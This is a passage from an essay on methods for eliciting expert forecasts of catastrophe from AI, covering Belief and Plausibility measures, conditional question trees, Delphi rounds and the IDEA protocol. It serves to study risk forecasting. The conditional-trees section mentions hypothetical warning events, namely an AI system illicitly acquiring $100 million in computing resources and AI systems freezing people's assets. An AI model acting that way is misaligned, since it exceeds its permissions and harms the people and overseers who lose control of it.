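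He hadn't seen anyone apply Belief and Plausibility to AI risk, and he didn't know whether they would be more accurate than probabilities. Analysts have had more practice with probabilities, but people may find it easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. His main aim was clearer communication, but he cited no experiment on whether readers of AI forecasts understand these measures better than probabilities.

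Readers could easily misunderstand a Belief and a Plausibility. A headline could call extinction "99.7% plausible" or say that the evidence for it is only 0.1%, and both would describe the same expert. A minister who needs to know whether the risk is above 2% couldn't tell from a range that wide, and would have to decide how cautious to be on other grounds. Researchers could test the formats by describing this expert's view to some people as "25%", to others as "25%" with a statement of resilience, and to others as a Belief and a Plausibility. They could then ask everyone how much evidence the expert has.

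### Comparisons, wordings and counterarguments

Researchers can also try to improve the estimates themselves by changing how they ask for them. Comparisons with known small risks, such as death by lightning, are meant to help people judge tiny probabilities, but no trial has shown that they make answers about AI more accurate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests that forecasters first practise judging probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where rare events can be made to happen often enough for people to learn from their mistakes. The paper does not report a trial of this training.

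Using several wordings reveals framing effects but doesn't remove them. AI Impacts used four wordings for questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes, and the medians varied much less with wording than the forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. But all four questions asked for percentages, so the results don't show how AI researchers would answer in the 1-in-X format.

To counter overconfidence and confirmation bias, researchers can ask people to consider the opposite by writing down reasons why their answer might be wrong. Mellers and colleagues list this among promising methods and cite experiments that Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1980. Participants' confidence became more realistic when they gave reasons against their answers, but the questions were about general knowledge. In the geopolitical tournaments, better forecasters also scored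 higher on a test of willingness to look for contrary evidence, though this correlation doesn't show that the willingness improved their forecasts.

Someone with a p(doom) of 50% would list ways AI could turn out well, and someone with 0.1% would list ways it could end in disaster. Researchers would need to ask both groups, because support theory predicts that listing possibilities on one side will move an estimate even if the estimate was accurate. The 2022 tournament is discouraging, since four months of opposing arguments changed few minds. But participants there mostly heard other people's objections, and coming up with their own may work better.

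### Agreeing in advance on what would count as evidence

The LessWrong essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even ideal reasoners might never agree on p(doom). If optimists and pessimists both expect the years before a catastrophe to look normal, another normal year has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes anyone's odds. Some events could even widen the disagreement. If a new AI system finds a large number of unknown security flaws, a pessimist may conclude that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, while an optimist may conclude that the scare will lead governments to regulate it in time.

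The essay presents its conclusions as mathematical results, but they depend on the assumption that the available evidence can't separate the rival views. That may be false for AI, because optimists and pessimists could well expect different things in the next few years. Either way, the essay's remedy makes sense: the two camps should agree beforehand on events that would have to precede a catastrophe, and on whether each would raise or lower their estimates. One example is an AI system illicitly acquiring computing resources worth $100 million.

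In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried a method of finding such events. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would greatly change their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or didn't happen.

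These answers have to be consistent. If a forecaster's p(doom) is 1%, and an event with a 10% chance would raise it to 5.5%, then she must lower it to 0.5% if the event doesn't happen, because 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%. This gives some protection against vivid stories, since she can't estimate how likely a story's ending is without also estimating how likely its beginning is. It also guards against confirmation bias, because she has said in advance what would change her mind.

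McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the forecasters expected the answers to change their estimates. A question ranks low if it asks about an event that would change the estimates completely but almost certainly won't happen. Of the 13 questions they selected, nine scored higher than all ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Those that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One of the best asked whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will cause a serious loss of rights or property, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year.

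The trial shows that interviews can produce questions that forecasters consider more informative. It doesn't show that the method makes anyone's p(doom) more accurate, and with only eight forecasters, the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The forecasters also may not change their minds as they said they would, which researchers can start to check when the first questions resolve in 2030. The method is also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend a shorter version for most uses.

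### Rounds of anonymous estimates

Group discussion can bring out overlooked arguments, but people may also defer to a famous colleague or to the majority. The Delphi method is meant to prevent this deference by keeping answers anonymous. Experts give their estimates and reasons, see a summary of everyone else's, and can then revise their own.

The MIT-led study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks up to 2030, using three such rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, instead of giving a single number. This let them express confidence that some harm would occur and doubt about how bad it would be.

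Experts estimated the probability of catastrophe twice, once assuming that governments and companies continue as before, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks. For dangerous capabilities in AI systems, the average probability fell from 21.5% in the first case to 12% in the second. This difference is more useful to a government than a single p(doom) because it estimates what a policy might achieve. But the researchers deliberately described the efforts only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies.

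The answer format itself may have influenced the estimates. An expert who had no idea and divided the 100 points equally among the five levels would give 20 to catastrophe, close to the 21.5% average for dangerous capabilities. Other risks got much lower averages, so the experts as a whole weren't simply dividing the points equally. But everyone used the same five levels, so the study can't show how much the number of levels mattered. Giving a random half of the experts a scale with two catastrophic levels would help measure this.

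Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates for individual risks into an overall probability, because the risks are probably correlated and the experts weren't asked about the combined probability. For example, the experts put 18 risks above 10%. If these were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but correlation between the risks would change that figure.

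The study had no comparison group that answered only once, so it can't show whether the rounds reduced bias. The rounds could even have added bias, since a chart of everyone's earlier answers may act as an anchor. At the end, the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe is. Saeri and colleagues think the Delphi method exposes such disagreements but doesn't resolve them.

A modified version of the method, called IDEA, also tries to reduce overconfidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that experts first make estimates alone, then discuss their disagreements and estimate again, without having to reach a consensus. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes how experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They don't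 have to give a range they are 98% sure of, which people in Alpert and Raiffa's experiment made far too narrow. The evidence that IDEA helps comes from earlier work on the protocol, not from a trial on AI risk. IDEA also takes a lot of effort, and a single model of ransomware attacks required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

Stronger evidence that discussion improves forecasts comes from the geopolitical tournaments, where researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams. Mellers and colleagues report that the teams were significantly more accurate in all four years. However, the teams talked openly rather than in anonymous rounds, and their questions resolved soon enough for them to learn from the results. To find out whether anonymous rounds work as well for AI, researchers could randomly assign experts to answer alone, in open teams or by the Delphi method, and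 score them on AI questions that resolve within a year.
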